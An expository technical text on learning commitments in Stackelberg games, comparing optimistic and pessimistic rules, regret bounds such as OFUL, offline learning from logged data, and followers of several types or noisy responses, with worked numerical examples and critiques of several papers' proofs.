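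Step 4 is a shortcut that can fail because it ignores the effect of the leader's longitude on the follower's latitude. Suppose θ_A points to the equator at 60 degrees east, θ_B points to 45 degrees north at longitude zero, and both have length one. As the ball shrinks, step 4 settles on the longitude of θ_A, 60 degrees east. The follower then chooses the point on that meridian closest to θ_B, at 63 degrees north, and the leader earns 0.447. If she committed to 36 degrees east instead, he would choose 51 degrees north and she would earn 0.575. With the shortcut, she keeps losing 0.127 a round however much she learns. The shortcut gives the right answer if θ_B points to the equator within 90 degrees of the longitude of θ_A, since the follower then stays on the equator.

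## Regret when the game is repeated

In a repeated game, the leader can solve the max-min or max-max problem again before each commitment, using a ball based on everything she has seen so far. Her commitment determines both what she earns in this round and what she will know in the next. Neither type of leader plans for what she will learn, but the two end up with very different data.

### Why an optimist's losses add up slowly

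Suppose the leader can predict the follower's responses and the ball contains her true payoffs. Let x_t be the optimist's commitment in round t and x\* the best commitment under the true parameters. Since the truth is in the ball, x\* pays at most its best case. The best case of x_t is at least as high, because the optimist chose x_t for having the highest one. And x_t pays at least its own worst case. Therefore

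regret in round t = u_L(x\*) − u_L(x_t) ≤ best case of x_t − worst case of x_t = width of x_t.

An optimist can have large regret only when she plays a commitment she knows little about, and playing it gives her data on it. By the same argument, a pessimist's regret is at most the width of the interval for the value of the optimal commitment x\*, but she may never play x\* and so may not get the data that would narrow the interval.

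Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call their optimistic algorithm OFUL, for optimism in the face of uncertainty in linear problems, and prove that the widths shrink fast enough for total regret to grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Let V_t be the matrix V built from the rounds before t, r_t the radius, and φ_t the features of the commitment. Write q_t = √(φ_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ φ_t), so that the width is 2r_t q_t. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no round can cost more than 2. The radius never shrinks in this norm, so as long as r_T is at least 1, regret in round t is at most 2r_T times the smaller of 1 and q_t. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

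R_T ≤ 2 r_T √(T · Σ min(1, q_t²)).

The sum under the root grows only logarithmically. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that each round multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + q_t². If no feature vector is longer than 1 and there are d features, the determinant can't exceed (λ + T/d)^d, and so

Σ min(1, q_t²) ≤ 2 log(det V / det λI) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)).

For example, with four features and λ = 1, the determinant can grow by a factor of at most 251⁴ in 1,000 rounds. Each round with q_t of 1 or more at least doubles it, so there can be at most 31 such rounds. The radius grows as √(d log T), so total regret is of order d√T log T. Ignoring the logarithm, playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies total regret by 10 and divides average regret per round by 10.

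The follower's response makes the leader's payoff jump, but the argument still holds if the leader knows where the jumps are, because OFUL works with almost any bounded set of feature vectors. If she mixes, V grows by the features of the action she draws rather than the average features of her commitment. The norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, so the bound still holds on average over her draws.

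The guarantee is weak in short games. With four features, noise of size 1, λ = 1, S = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the trivial limit of 2T until about round 3,200. Actual regret can be much lower than the bound. In a two-dimensional test by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues over 10,000 rounds, OFUL had much less regret than an earlier algorithm with a larger confidence ball.

They also tested a version that chooses a new parameter only when the determinant has grown by a fixed factor. Its regret was similar, and it needed about 350 times less computation. This helps a leader whose nested problem takes a lot of computation. If she waits for the determinant to double, she solves the problem only about 30 times in the 1,000 rounds of the example above.

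### A pessimist who stops learning

Suppose the leader knows that one commitment pays 0.5. She estimates that another pays 0.45, give or take 0.2, and its true payoff is 0.6. The max-min leader compares 0.5 with a worst case of 0.25 and plays the first commitment. She learns nothing about the second, so she makes the same choice every round and loses 0.1 each time, or 100 over a thousand rounds. The max-max leader compares 0.5 with a best case of 0.65 and plays the second commitment. As long as her range of estimates contains the true payoff, the best case stays at or above 0.6, so she keeps playing the second commitment and loses nothing.

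If the second commitment's true payoff were 0.3, the optimist would lose 0.2 a round until its best case fell below 0.5, while the pessimist would lose nothing. Optimism limits the damage because an optimist's mistakes generate the data that corrects them. A pessimist can repeat the same mistake indefinitely because it may never collect that data.

A pessimist doesn't always get stuck. In the small game, the leader who knew the follower's payoffs had 123 rounds of data and a max-min commitment of 0.375 on Top. Under it she draws Top in some rounds and Bottom in others, so she learns about both rows when the follower plays Right. If the draws and payoffs match their averages, she reaches the optimal even mixture after about 30 more rounds, having lost less than 4 in total.

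The optimist does worse in the same game. For simplicity, suppose she chooses only between Top for certain and the even mixture. Top's best case starts at 9.72, and she plays it 14 times before its best case drops below the mixture's, which adds 21 to her regret. She will also try Top again later, because the mixture's best case falls as she plays it. The pessimist does well here because the commitments she prefers provide the data she needs, and the ones she avoids are bad.

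### Whether the gap between the two values limits regret

Liu and colleagues state that the leader's regret in a round is at most the max-max value minus the max-min value. They sum this difference over the rounds to bound total regret.

For a max-min leader, the bound holds if the ball contains the truth and she predicts the follower's responses correctly, because the best commitment then yields at most the max-max value and hers yields at least the max-min value. But the gap between these values needn't shrink. In the stalled example it is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 in every round, so the sum of the gaps grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as does her regret.

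The gap between the max-max and max-min values does not bound a max-max leader's regret. Suppose one commitment is known to pay 0.5, and the leader estimates that another pays 0.3 ± 0.4 when it really pays −0.1. The max-max value is 0.7 and the max-min value is 0.5, so the gap is 0.2. The leader plays the second commitment because its best case is 0.7, and her regret is 0.6. The width of that commitment's range, 0.8, does bound her regret. The gap still fails to bound regret when the uncertainty ball is centred on the true payoff, as in Liu and colleagues' work. With a range of −0.1 ± 0.8, both values are unchanged and her regret is still 0.6.

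The bound can also fail when a max-min leader uses the wrong model of the follower. Suppose the leader knows her own payoffs in the game where the follower's payoff γ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The optimistic follower defined by Liu and colleagues would play Right at 6/11, so the leader's max-min and max-max values are both 3.545 and the gap is zero. But her regret is 1.955 against a follower who knows that γ is 1. If she instead guards against every plausible response, her values are 3.444 and 3.545, and the gap of 0.101 exceeds her regret of 0.056.

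### GISA's guarantee and its experiments

GISA, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues use to play the game on a sphere, follows neither the max-min nor the max-max rule, so the gap bound doesn't automatically apply to it. Their main theorem covers it by making a claim about any learning algorithm. If the true parameter lies within distance C of the estimate, they state that regret in a round is at most of order

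arccos(1 − C²/2),

which is the angle between two points on the unit sphere that are C apart. For small C the angle is almost exactly C, and for C = 1 it is 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians. Regret would therefore shrink in proportion to the radius.

The proof converts the confidence ball into a cap on the sphere, projects the cap onto the set of points available under one follower action, and argues that projection can't increase the angle between two points. This is true of the straight-line distance but not of the angle. For example, two points at 80 degrees north, at longitudes 0 and 90 degrees east, are about 14 degrees apart, but their projections onto the plane of the equator are 90 degrees apart.

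A simpler argument proves the result for a max-min leader who can predict the follower's responses. Every pure commitment on the sphere has features of length one, and mixing can only shorten them, so in a round ball of radius C every commitment has width at most 2C. The gap between the two values is at most the width of the max-max commitment, so her regret is at most 2C.

The claim is not true of every algorithm, including GISA, whose shortcut described in the previous section can lower the leader's payoff by 0.127 a round however small C becomes. Errors about the follower can lower it by more, because his response can jump even on the sphere. Suppose the leader's payoff is highest at the north pole and the follower's is highest one degree south of the equator at longitude zero, but she estimates that his is highest one degree north. If she commits to longitude 180, she expects him to choose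 the north pole, the nearest point on that line to his estimated optimum, which would give her 1. He goes to the south pole instead, and she gets −1. She could have had −0.02 by choosing longitude zero, so she loses 0.98 from an error of two degrees.

The theorem also helps only if C shrinks. The smallest ball that contains the ellipsoid has a radius equal to the ellipsoid's radius divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how much data the leader has in the direction she has explored least. The ellipsoid's radius grows roughly as √(log T), so C shrinks only if the data in every direction grows faster than log T. In the small game, a leader who kept playing Top with probability 1/5 for a million rounds would never have seen the follower play Left, and the ball's radius would have risen from 9.72 to about 11.6.

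Liu and colleagues assume a well-conditioned matrix and a small q_t, but they don't prove that GISA produces them. GISA's random exploration may stop early when the two players' interests are far apart.

A leader could force the radius to shrink by exploring every direction for n rounds and then playing the best commitment under her estimate. If she loses about 1 in each exploratory round and about 1/√n in each later round, her total loss over T rounds is about n + T/√n. The best n grows as T^(2/3), and so does her regret. Over a million rounds she would lose about 19,000. OFUL avoids this loss because its widths depend only on how much data the leader has in the directions she uses.

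Liu and colleagues also tested GISA in three simulated games, with 1,000 trials of each, and report less regret than the baselines.

- In the first game, each player picks one number. The follower earns −α₁b² + α₂ab, so his best response, α₂a/(2α₁), changes smoothly with the leader's number a. She earns θ₁a + θ₂ log(1 + b²) − θ₃a²/2. The example they give is an energy company that sets prices before consumers decide how much to use.
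- The second is the pricing game between a supplier and a retailer, with the algorithm of Liu and Rong as the baseline.
- The third is a security game in which each player spreads a limited budget over five targets.

In the first and third games, both players in the baseline ran the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and shrinks the bonus as the option is tried. Liu and colleagues call this benchmark simplistic. UCB learns about each option separately, while GISA uses features that let it generalise from one option to another. They didn't compare GISA with OFUL on the same features, which would have shown whether the advantage came from how GISA chooses commitments or only from the features. They also didn't test a max-min or max-max leader on those features.

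In the security game, the leader has no strategic reason to commit. The follower's payoff is θ_B · (a − b) − θ_B · b², with squares taken target by target. The leader's action a enters only through the added term θ_B · a, so the follower's best response is the same whatever she does. The leader's payoff, θ_A · (a − b) − θ_A · a², is also the sum of a term in her action and a term in his. The experiment therefore tests how well two players learn separate problems. None of the three games tests an abrupt change in the follower's choice like the one in the two-by-two game.

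### A thousand rounds at an edge

Suppose the leader plays the game with γ between 0.8 and 1.2 for 1,000 rounds against a myopic follower whose true γ is 1. She knows her own payoffs and sees his actions but not his payoffs. To "try" a value of γ, she plays Top with probability γ/(1 + γ), the highest probability at which a follower with that γ would play Right, given that he breaks ties in her favour.

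| Leader | What she does | Rounds in which he plays Left | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Tries 0.8 in every round | 0 | 55.6 |
| Max-max, on a grid of 0.01 | Tries 1.20, 1.19, 1.18 and so on until he plays Right, then stays there | 20 | 39.5 |
| Bisecting | Tries the middle of the remaining range five times, then stays at its lower end | 4 | 8.0 |

The pessimistic leader loses 0.056 per round and never improves, because the follower would play Right for every γ in her range, so seeing him play it rules out no value of γ.

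The optimistic leader learns slowly. When the follower plays Left, she learns that γ is below the value she tried, but she always tries the highest value still possible, so she rules out only that value. Without a grid, she would lower her guess by an arbitrarily small amount each time, and he would keep playing Left. Over 1,000 rounds she would lose almost 2,000.

Her regret in each round is still at most the width of her commitment, but that width stays at 2 until she has almost found the edge. The proof for OFUL doesn't carry over, because it requires widths that shrink as data accumulates.

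With a coarser grid, the leader finds the edge sooner but may end up further below it. With a step of s, she fails about 0.2/s times and loses about 2 each time. She then stops, on average, s/2 below the true γ and loses about s/8 a round. Over 1,000 rounds, the best step is about 0.057, for a total loss of about 14. If she uses the best step for T rounds, her total loss grows as √T.

The bisecting leader first tries 1. The follower is indifferent and plays Right, so the leader learns that γ is at least 1. She then tries 1.1, 1.05, 1.025 and 1.0125, and each time he plays Left and she loses about 2. After that she stays at 1, which is optimal. If he broke ties against her, he would play Left on the first attempt and Right on the next four. She would settle at 0.9875 and lose about 5.2 in total. If γ were equally likely to be anywhere in the range, her average loss would be about 6.6.

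Each attempt halves the range, so the number of attempts she needs and her loss grow only as log T. The attempts reduce her total loss only if enough rounds remain. In a ten-round game, the max-min leader loses 0.56 in total, while a single failed attempt adds about 2 to the loss. The pessimist stays ahead of the optimist on the 0.01 grid until about round 710.

Bisection requires a single unknown number and a follower who never changes. With more leader actions, the edge is a line or a higher-dimensional surface that the leader has to locate in every direction. Bollini and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Peng and co-authors that regret can grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, even with only one type of follower.

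### What a follower's responses can hide

In the two-by-two game, the leader learns from every response which side of the edge she is on. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a game in which almost every response gives her no information, even though both players have the same linear payoff.

The leader picks a vector a of length at most one, with d − 1 coordinates, and the follower picks a number b between 0 and 1. Both earn

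(1 − b)(w · a) + b(1 − Δ),

where w is a vector of length one that he knows and she doesn't. He chooses b = 1 unless w · a exceeds 1 − Δ. From almost every choice of a, then, she sees b = 1 and earns 1 − Δ. She can improve only by finding the small set of vectors that point nearly the same way as w. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, a random direction has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in that set. With d = 20 the chance is about 1 in 30 million.

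Zhao and colleagues prove that for every d of at least 4, there is a set of features such that every algorithm has regret of at least order T^((d−4)/(d−2)) in some game. For d = 10 this is T^0.75, and as d grows the exponent approaches 1, which would mean that the leader never learns. They also give an algorithm with regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for any linear game of this kind. If the follower instead let the leader choose b, she could set it to zero and learn w from ordinary linear data, with regret of order d√T. Zhao and colleagues call this the curse of expertise, and give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively and never finds out that this is dangerous, because human drivers always get out of its way.

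An expert follower can also speed up the leader's learning. In one game, she learns most by copying him, as when a robot drops goods partway and a worker carries them the rest of the way. Her regret grows as log² T if she sees his responses, compared with √T if she sees only her payoff. In another game, seeing his responses reduces her regret from at least T^((d−4)/(d−2)) to √T. In each of these results the players share a payoff, so a small change in his response can't help him while hurting her.

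### Followers of several types

A leader often meets a different follower each round. If she knows each follower type's payoffs but not how common each type is, the problem becomes linear again. In *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025) represent each commitment as a list of the leader's payoffs against each type. Her expected payoff is the sum of these payoffs weighted by the unknown type probabilities, so the list serves as φ(x) and the probabilities as θ.

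For example, suppose some followers have γ = 0.8 and the rest have γ = 1.2. Playing Top with probability 4/9 gives the leader 3.444 against either type. Playing it with probability 6/11 gives her 1.545 against the first type and 3.545 against the second, so it is better only if more than 95 per cent of followers are of the second type. Her payoff against each type still jumps, but she knows those payoffs. She doesn't know the proportion of each type, but a small error in it changes her expected payoff only slightly. If the types are equally common, each trial of 6/11 gives her 0.90 less on average than playing 4/9, and an optimist stops trying it once her highest plausible estimate of the second type's share drops below 95 per cent.

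Balcan and colleagues allow the payoffs to vary with conditions that both players see before each round, such as how crowded an airport is. With K types drawn at random, they use OFUL to choose among the lists and obtain regret of order K√T log T. The best earlier rate for a leader who sees only the follower's action was about T^(2/3). Balcan and colleagues also obtain the √T rate, up to logarithms, when an adversary picks the types but the conditions are random, and when the leader's own payoffs are also unknown but linear. The number of commitments to compare can be exponentially large, so low regret doesn't guarantee fast computation.

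With n followers, there are K^n possible combinations of types, and the same reduction gives regret of order K^n √T. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* instead applies optimism to the regions in which every type's response stays the same. If the leader has L actions and each follower has A, the regret is of order √(n^L K^L A^(2L) L T). For ten followers with two types and two actions each, and a leader with two actions, this reduces the factor multiplying √T from 1,024 to 113, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the leader sees each follower's type after the round, the factor is about 1.4. Even with that information, no algorithm can do better than order √(min(L, nK) T).

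All these results require some regularity in the conditions and types the leader faces. If an adversary chooses both, regret can grow in proportion to T. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, study games where the conditions predict the type through an unknown rule from a known collection, and the leader sees the type after each round. They define the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension, which measures how complex the collection is for a particular game, and prove that it bounds the best achievable regret from above and below. An ordinary measure of how hard the types are to predict can be infinite in games where the leader still learns to play optimally, because she doesn't need to tell two types apart when confusing them lowers her payoff only slightly.

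Bollini and colleagues prove that if the leader also doesn't know the types' payoffs and sees only their actions, no algorithm can keep her regret low in every game. They build about 2^(2B) games, where B is the number of bits needed to write down a follower's payoff. Each game has a different small region of commitments where every type plays the only action that benefits the leader. Outside that region she sees the same actions in all the games, so she may have to search the regions one at a time. Her regret is of order 2^(2B) after about that many rounds, which is about 10¹⁹ rounds for 32-bit payoffs. Bisection can't help because she can't learn from a failed attempt which way to move.

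If the leader also sees each follower's type, Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √T for a fixed number of leader actions. In each stage of the algorithm, the leader estimates how common each type is, ignores the very rare types, finds the commitments at which the other types change their responses, and discards commitments that are too far from optimal. She then halves the error she tolerates and repeats the process on the remaining commitments.

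Discarding commitments in this way is a third approach, besides always playing the max-min or the max-max commitment. A leader can safely discard a commitment once its best case is below the max-min value, since she can already guarantee more. In the stalled example, the uncertain commitment has a best case of 0.65, above the max-min value of 0.5, so she would keep testing it and learn that its payoff is 0.6.

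## Choosing one commitment from data already collected

Some leaders cannot test anything before they commit. A supplier may have to print next year's price list from last year's sales, and port defenders may have to set a patrol plan from old incident records. Such a leader uses a log of past commitments, responses and payoffs to pick one commitment. Her loss in each round is the payoff of the truly best commitment x\* minus the payoff of the one she picks, and it recurs until she can change her commitment.

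### What the log has to cover

Suppose that the leader can predict the follower's responses and that her ball contains her true payoffs. If x_min is the max-min commitment, then

u_L(x_min) ≥ worst case of x_min ≥ worst case of x\* ≥ u_L(x\*) − width of x\*.

The first step holds because the true payoffs are in the ball, and the second because x_min has the highest worst case of all commitments. The third holds because the true payoff of x\* exceeds its worst case by at most the width of x\*. The pessimist's loss is therefore at most that width.

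The bound does not depend on the widths of the other commitments. If x\* is a pure commitment whose feature vector has length one, and the log contains n rounds of it, its width is at most 2r/√(λ + n), where r is the radius of the ellipsoid and λ is the strength of the least-squares penalty. This limit holds even if the log contains no other commitments.

As in repeated play, an optimistic leader's loss is at most the width of the commitment she picks. But she tends to pick one with a large width, and because the log is fixed, no new data will correct that choice.

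Trusting the estimates can be almost as bad. Suppose one commitment has an expected payoff of 0.6 and appears 10,000 times in the log, while 50 others have expected payoffs of 0.3 and appear four times each. Every payoff has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. Each rare commitment's average then has a standard error of 0.25, and the highest of the 50 averages will typically be about 0.86. A leader who picks the highest average will almost certainly pick a bad commitment and lose 0.3 in expected payoff. If she first subtracts three standard errors from each average, she will almost certainly pick the good one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the guarantees require a log that covers every policy without pessimism, but only one good policy with it.

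In the small game after 123 rounds, the pessimist's commitment loses 0.125 a round and the optimist's loses 1.5. Over a thousand rounds without revision, the losses total 125 and 1,500. The pessimist's guarantee is much looser than her actual loss, since the best commitment, the even mixture, has a width of 2.17.

The same proof works with any commitment x in place of x\*:

loss ≤ [u_L(x\*) − u_L(x)] + width of x.

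So the log doesn't need to cover the best commitment if it covers one that is nearly as good. This helps most when the follower's payoffs are uncertain. In the game where γ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the even mixture has a width of 2 no matter how narrow the range around 1 is. Playing Top with probability 4/9 has a width of zero and gives the leader only 0.056 less, so the pessimist loses at most 0.056.

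Pessimism isn't always the better rule for a fixed log. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) reports an earlier proof that, for a single decision-maker with separate options, the optimistic and pessimistic rules are both as good as possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. A pessimistic leader can miss the best commitment when the log has plenty of data on mediocre commitments and little on the best one. Pessimism has the advantage under a criterion that accounts for how hard the best policy is to learn. Leaders have good reason to be pessimistic if their log comes from competent predecessors, but less if it comes from poor ones.

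The leader also can't tell from the log whether it covers x\*, because she doesn't know x\*. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls such conditions circular for that reason. She can compute an upper bound on her loss, the max-max value minus the max-min value. In the small game that bound is 7.37, most of it because the log has no data on Top-Left.

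A leader who learns the follower's payoffs from noisy samples also needs data on his alternatives at x\*, though still not at other commitments. Without data on a response to x\*, she can't rule it out, and it may be the one that hurts her. Finding a *Nash* equilibrium of a zero-sum game requires still more data. According to *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026), the log must cover every deviation that one player could make alone. A Stackelberg leader who can see which action a perfectly rational follower chose at x\* needs no data on the alternatives, because his choice shows that none of them is better for him.

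### Two games that no sample can separate

The guarantee is useful only if x\*, or a commitment nearly as good, has a small width. Bai, Jin, Wang and Xiong prove in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* that sometimes no such commitment exists. Their learner has more power than one working from a log, because she chooses both players' actions as often as she likes and sees noisy samples of both payoffs. The leader's commitments are pure. In the following game, every payoff is 0 or 1, some fixed and some random, and the cells show the average payoffs.

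| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, (1 + κ)/2 | 0, (1 − κ)/2 |
| Bottom | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |

The second game swaps the follower's two payoffs in the top row and is otherwise the same. In the first game he answers Top with Left, so Top gives the leader 1 and is her best commitment. In the second he answers Top with Right, so Top gives her 0 and she should play Bottom, which gives her 1/2. The wrong choice lowers her payoff by 1/2 in either game.

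For a sample of n observations, Bai and colleagues set κ = 1/√(13.5n), so with 1,000 observations the follower's two averages in the top row are 0.504 and 0.496. They show that, with this κ, the probability of any event in the data differs between the two games by at most 1/3. The probabilities of a wrong choice in the two games must therefore add up to at least 2/3, so any algorithm errs by 1/2 with probability at least 1/3 in at least one of the games.

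The theorem holds for every sample size, but the games it uses depend on the sample size. In any one game with κ above zero, enough data will show which column the follower prefers. With κ = 0.01, the difference between the follower's two averages reaches three standard errors after about 45,000 observations of each column. But no single sample size is enough for all games.

Neither pessimism nor optimism avoids the loss here. The pessimist plays Bottom, gets 1/2 in both games, and loses 1/2 in the first. The optimist plays Top, gets 1 in the first game and 0 in the second, and loses 1/2 in the second. If the leader could mix, an even mixture would lose only 1/4 in each game. But unlike in the game with γ, she can't find a safe commitment close to Top. The follower is indifferent when she plays Bottom, so mixing Bottom with Top doesn't change the preference he has under Top.

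### Learning up to the gap

Since no algorithm can always find the best commitment, Bai and colleagues set a weaker target. They compare the leader's best payoff when the follower plays an exact best response with her best payoff when he may play any response within ε of his best. In both cases, he picks the allowed response that is worst for her. The difference between the two payoffs is gap_ε. It never grows as ε shrinks, and it is zero if the follower's best response beats his second-best by more than ε for every leader action. But for every ε there is a game in which the gap is at least 1/2.

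Their algorithm is a pessimist's:

1. Sample every pair of actions equally often, until all estimated payoffs are within ε/8 of the truth with high probability.
2. For each leader action, list the responses whose estimated payoff to the follower is within 3ε/4 of the highest.
3. Value the action by the lowest estimated payoff to the leader on that list, and choose the action with the highest value.

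A comparison of two estimates is wrong by at most 2 × ε/8 = ε/4. With a threshold of 3ε/4, the list therefore includes every response truly within ε/2 of the best, because such a response looks at most ε/2 + ε/4 = 3ε/4 worse. Every response on the list is truly at most 3ε/4 + ε/4 = ε worse than the best. So the leader always accounts for the follower's true best response and never guards against one more than ε below his best. These two facts limit her loss to gap_ε + ε.

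The algorithm needs on the order of AB/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, when the leader has A actions and the follower has B. For a two-by-two game with ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 18,500 observations of each cell, or 74,000 in all. Halving ε requires four times as many observations.

Bai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use fewer samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In their proof the leader's payoff depends only on the follower's column, and it is 1/2 + g + ε, 1/2 + ε or 1/2 in three equal groups of columns. The follower earns 1/2 in every cell except two in one hidden row, where a column from the first group pays him 1/2 + 2ε and a column from the second pays him 1/2 + 5ε/4. The hidden row is the best commitment and pays the leader 1/2 + g + ε. In every other row the follower is indifferent, and adverse tie-breaking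 leaves her with 1/2. The gap is g, because the second special column pays the follower only 3ε/4 less than the first. A leader who misses the hidden row loses g + ε, and to find it she has to sample most of the AB cells about 1/ε² times each.

With linear rewards, the number of samples needed no longer depends on the number of actions. The algorithm samples a "core set" of at most 4d log log d + 16 action pairs, where d is the number of features, and estimates both players' weights by least squares. It chooses the pairs so that data on them limit the error in the estimated rewards of every other pair. The algorithm needs about d²/ε² samples, while the lower bound is d/ε², so up to a factor of d could be unnecessary. Unlike a log that covers only x\*, a core set provides information about every action pair. The leader samples this broadly because she can choose what to sample and doesn't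 yet know x\*.

Bai and colleagues also consider a follower who makes a series of decisions after the leader commits, such as a worker who plans several periods of labour after a government sets the tax rate. With H decisions and S possible states, their method needs about H⁵S²AB/ε² rounds of play. To value a tax rate cautiously, the government has to know what it would earn from every plan that is nearly best for the worker, not only from the best one.

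An optimistic version breaks ties in the leader's favour and takes the highest payoff on each list. It needs the same order of samples, but its gap covers every leader action that looks competitive when the follower picks the near-best response she likes most, and measures how far her payoff falls when he picks a true best response instead. Suppose Bottom always gives her 0.6. Under Top, his best response gives her 0, and another response, worse for him by less than ε/2, gives her 1. The pessimist's gap is zero, and she plays Bottom. The optimist's gap is 1, and she plays Top and gets 0. If the two payoffs under Top are swapped, the optimist's gap is zero and she gets 1, while the pessimist still gets 0.6.

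Gan and colleagues show that the gap isn't a serious obstacle for most games with mixed commitments. The leader estimates both players' payoffs to within ε and plays the robust equilibrium of the estimated game with tolerance 2ε. She then gets at least her true robust value at tolerance 4ε, minus 2ε. If the inducibility gap Δ exceeds 4ε, the earlier bound on the price of robustness limits her loss to 4ε/Δ + 2ε, which goes to zero as the data accumulate. This bound doesn't apply to the two hard games because their inducibility gap is zero. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes about 50 times as many samples when Δ = 0.1 as when Δ = 1.

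### The same method with the sign reversed

*Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses one method to compare learning from repeated play with learning from a fixed log. The games last H steps. Each step has a state, in which the leader commits and one or more followers respond, and the next state depends on what everyone did. A government that sets company taxes each year plays such a game, since this year's taxes shape next year's economy. The followers are myopic. The learner knows everyone's rewards and has to learn only how the state changes.

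The method works backwards from the last step. At each step it uses past transitions to fit the leader's future payoff as a linear function of the features, and corrects the estimate for each action pair by

β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the matrix of past features, called V earlier, and β plays the role of the radius. During repeated play the method adds this term as a bonus, and with a fixed log it subtracts it as a penalty. It then solves an ordinary Stackelberg game in each state, with the corrected payoffs for the leader and the known rewards for the followers.

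Over K episodes of H steps, the version with the bonus has regret of order H²√(d³K), up to logarithms, or H²√(d³/K) per episode. The version with the penalty chooses one policy from a log of K episodes, and its loss is also of order H²√(d³/K), but only if the log covers the equilibrium. The general bound is

loss ≤ 3β × the expected sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over the steps of equilibrium play.

This extends the earlier result for x\* to many steps. If a share c of the episodes in the log resemble equilibrium play, the average term in the sum is at most about √(d/(cK)). The sum has H terms and β is of order dH, which gives the rate. If only one episode in a hundred resembles equilibrium play, the bound is ten times as large as it would be if all of them did. If none does, the bound may not shrink as K grows.

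The simpler calculation penalises each action pair separately, so a mixed commitment gets the average of the penalties on its outcomes. Max-min over the ball instead penalises the commitment's average features, and this penalty is smaller because mixing hedges against uncertainty about the payoffs. In the small game, with the earlier radius of 9.72, the separately penalised values after 123 rounds are 1.90 for Top-Right and 2.00 for Bottom-Right. A leader who used these values would play Bottom for certain and lose 0.5, whereas the max-min commitment over the ball loses 0.125.

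Zhong and colleagues avoid the edge by assuming that the rewards are known, so the learner can compute the followers' best responses exactly. They argue that designers usually set the rewards themselves, which fits a simulated economy better than a port whose attackers have private aims. For unknown rewards, they propose exploring first and then treating the estimated rewards as exact. This works if the estimated values of policies are close to the true ones, but at an edge they may not be. A leader who took γ to be 1.05 when it was 1 expected 3.512 and got 1.512.

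### Followers who respond with noise

Chen, Wang and Yang (2023), in *Actions Speak What You Want*, drop the assumption of known rewards. Their leader sees the follower's actions but never his payoffs, and he chooses with some randomness. For a myopic follower, the probability of response b to commitment x is

exp(η u_F(x, b)) / Σ exp(η u_F(x, b′)), summed over all his actions b′.

This is one form of the quantal response mentioned earlier. A follower responds this way if he maximises his payoff plus 1/η times the entropy of his choice, which measures how random the choice is. With a large η he almost always picks the best response, and with η near zero he picks at random.

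The noise helps the leader in two ways. First, how often the follower picks each action reveals how much he prefers it. Suppose η is 10, γ is the only unknown payoff in the small game, and the log contains 400 rounds at the even mixture, in 220 of which he played Right. The log-odds of Right are 0.20, which the formula sets equal to 10 × (γ − 1)/2, so the estimate of γ is 1.04, with a standard error of 0.02. If he were perfectly rational and had a strict preference, he would have made the same choice in all 400 rounds, and she would have learned only which action he preferred at that mixture.

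Second, small errors no longer cause large losses. With η at 10 and γ at 1, the leader's payoff is the smooth curve from the earlier example, which peaks when she plays Top with probability about 0.32. If she believes γ is 1.05, she plays Top with probability 0.334 and loses 0.0025. Against a rational follower, she would lose 1.99 from the same mistake.

To be cautious, Chen and colleagues build a confidence set from the follower's choices. It contains every parameter whose likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed responses, is close enough to the highest. They then offer three ways to choose a commitment:

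- Maximise the worst value over the set, which is the max-min rule and is hard to compute.
- Maximise over the commitment and the parameter together, minus a penalty large enough to keep the result pessimistic.
- Use the single most likely parameter and subtract a penalty, which is the easiest to compute.

For the first two, with T logged episodes, the loss is at most of order

d^(3/2)H²/√(c₁T) + (1 + ηB)H²d/√(c₂T) + e^(4ηB)(1 + ηB)³H²d²/(c₂T),

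up to logarithms. B limits the size of the follower's payoff advantages, and c₁ and c₂ measure how well the log covers the optimal policy for learning the leader's values and the follower's preferences. The exponential term shrinks faster than the others but starts out enormous. With ηB = 10 and d = 4 in a one-step game with full coverage, it doesn't fall below 1 until T exceeds 10²¹. In the third method an exponential factor, e^(2ηB), also multiplies the second term. Actual losses may be far smaller than these bounds, but the bounds become useless as the follower approaches perfect rationality, where the hard games of Bai and colleagues apply.

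A log with only one commitment in it can mislead, however long it is. Suppose the leader always played Top with probability 1/5 and doesn't know any of the follower's payoffs. From the log she can learn that he prefers Right by 0.6 at that mixture. This fits the truth, that he prefers Left by 1 under Top and Right by 1 under Bottom, but it fits equally well if the two margins are 0.2 and 0.8. If she assumed the second pair, she would predict that he plays Right 95 per cent of the time at an even mixture, when he would actually do so half the time. Data from a second commitment would let her tell the two pairs apart. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend logs with varied commitments, and their condition on c₂ makes this precise. A log of one commitment meets the condition only if that commitment already resembles the best one.

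*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) also estimates the follower's payoffs from his noisy responses and uses the estimate to choose the leader's commitment. Its method also requires a positive inducibility gap σ. If σ is more than five times the error ε in the recovered payoffs, suitably scaled, the leader can build a commitment whose loss is of order ε/σ.

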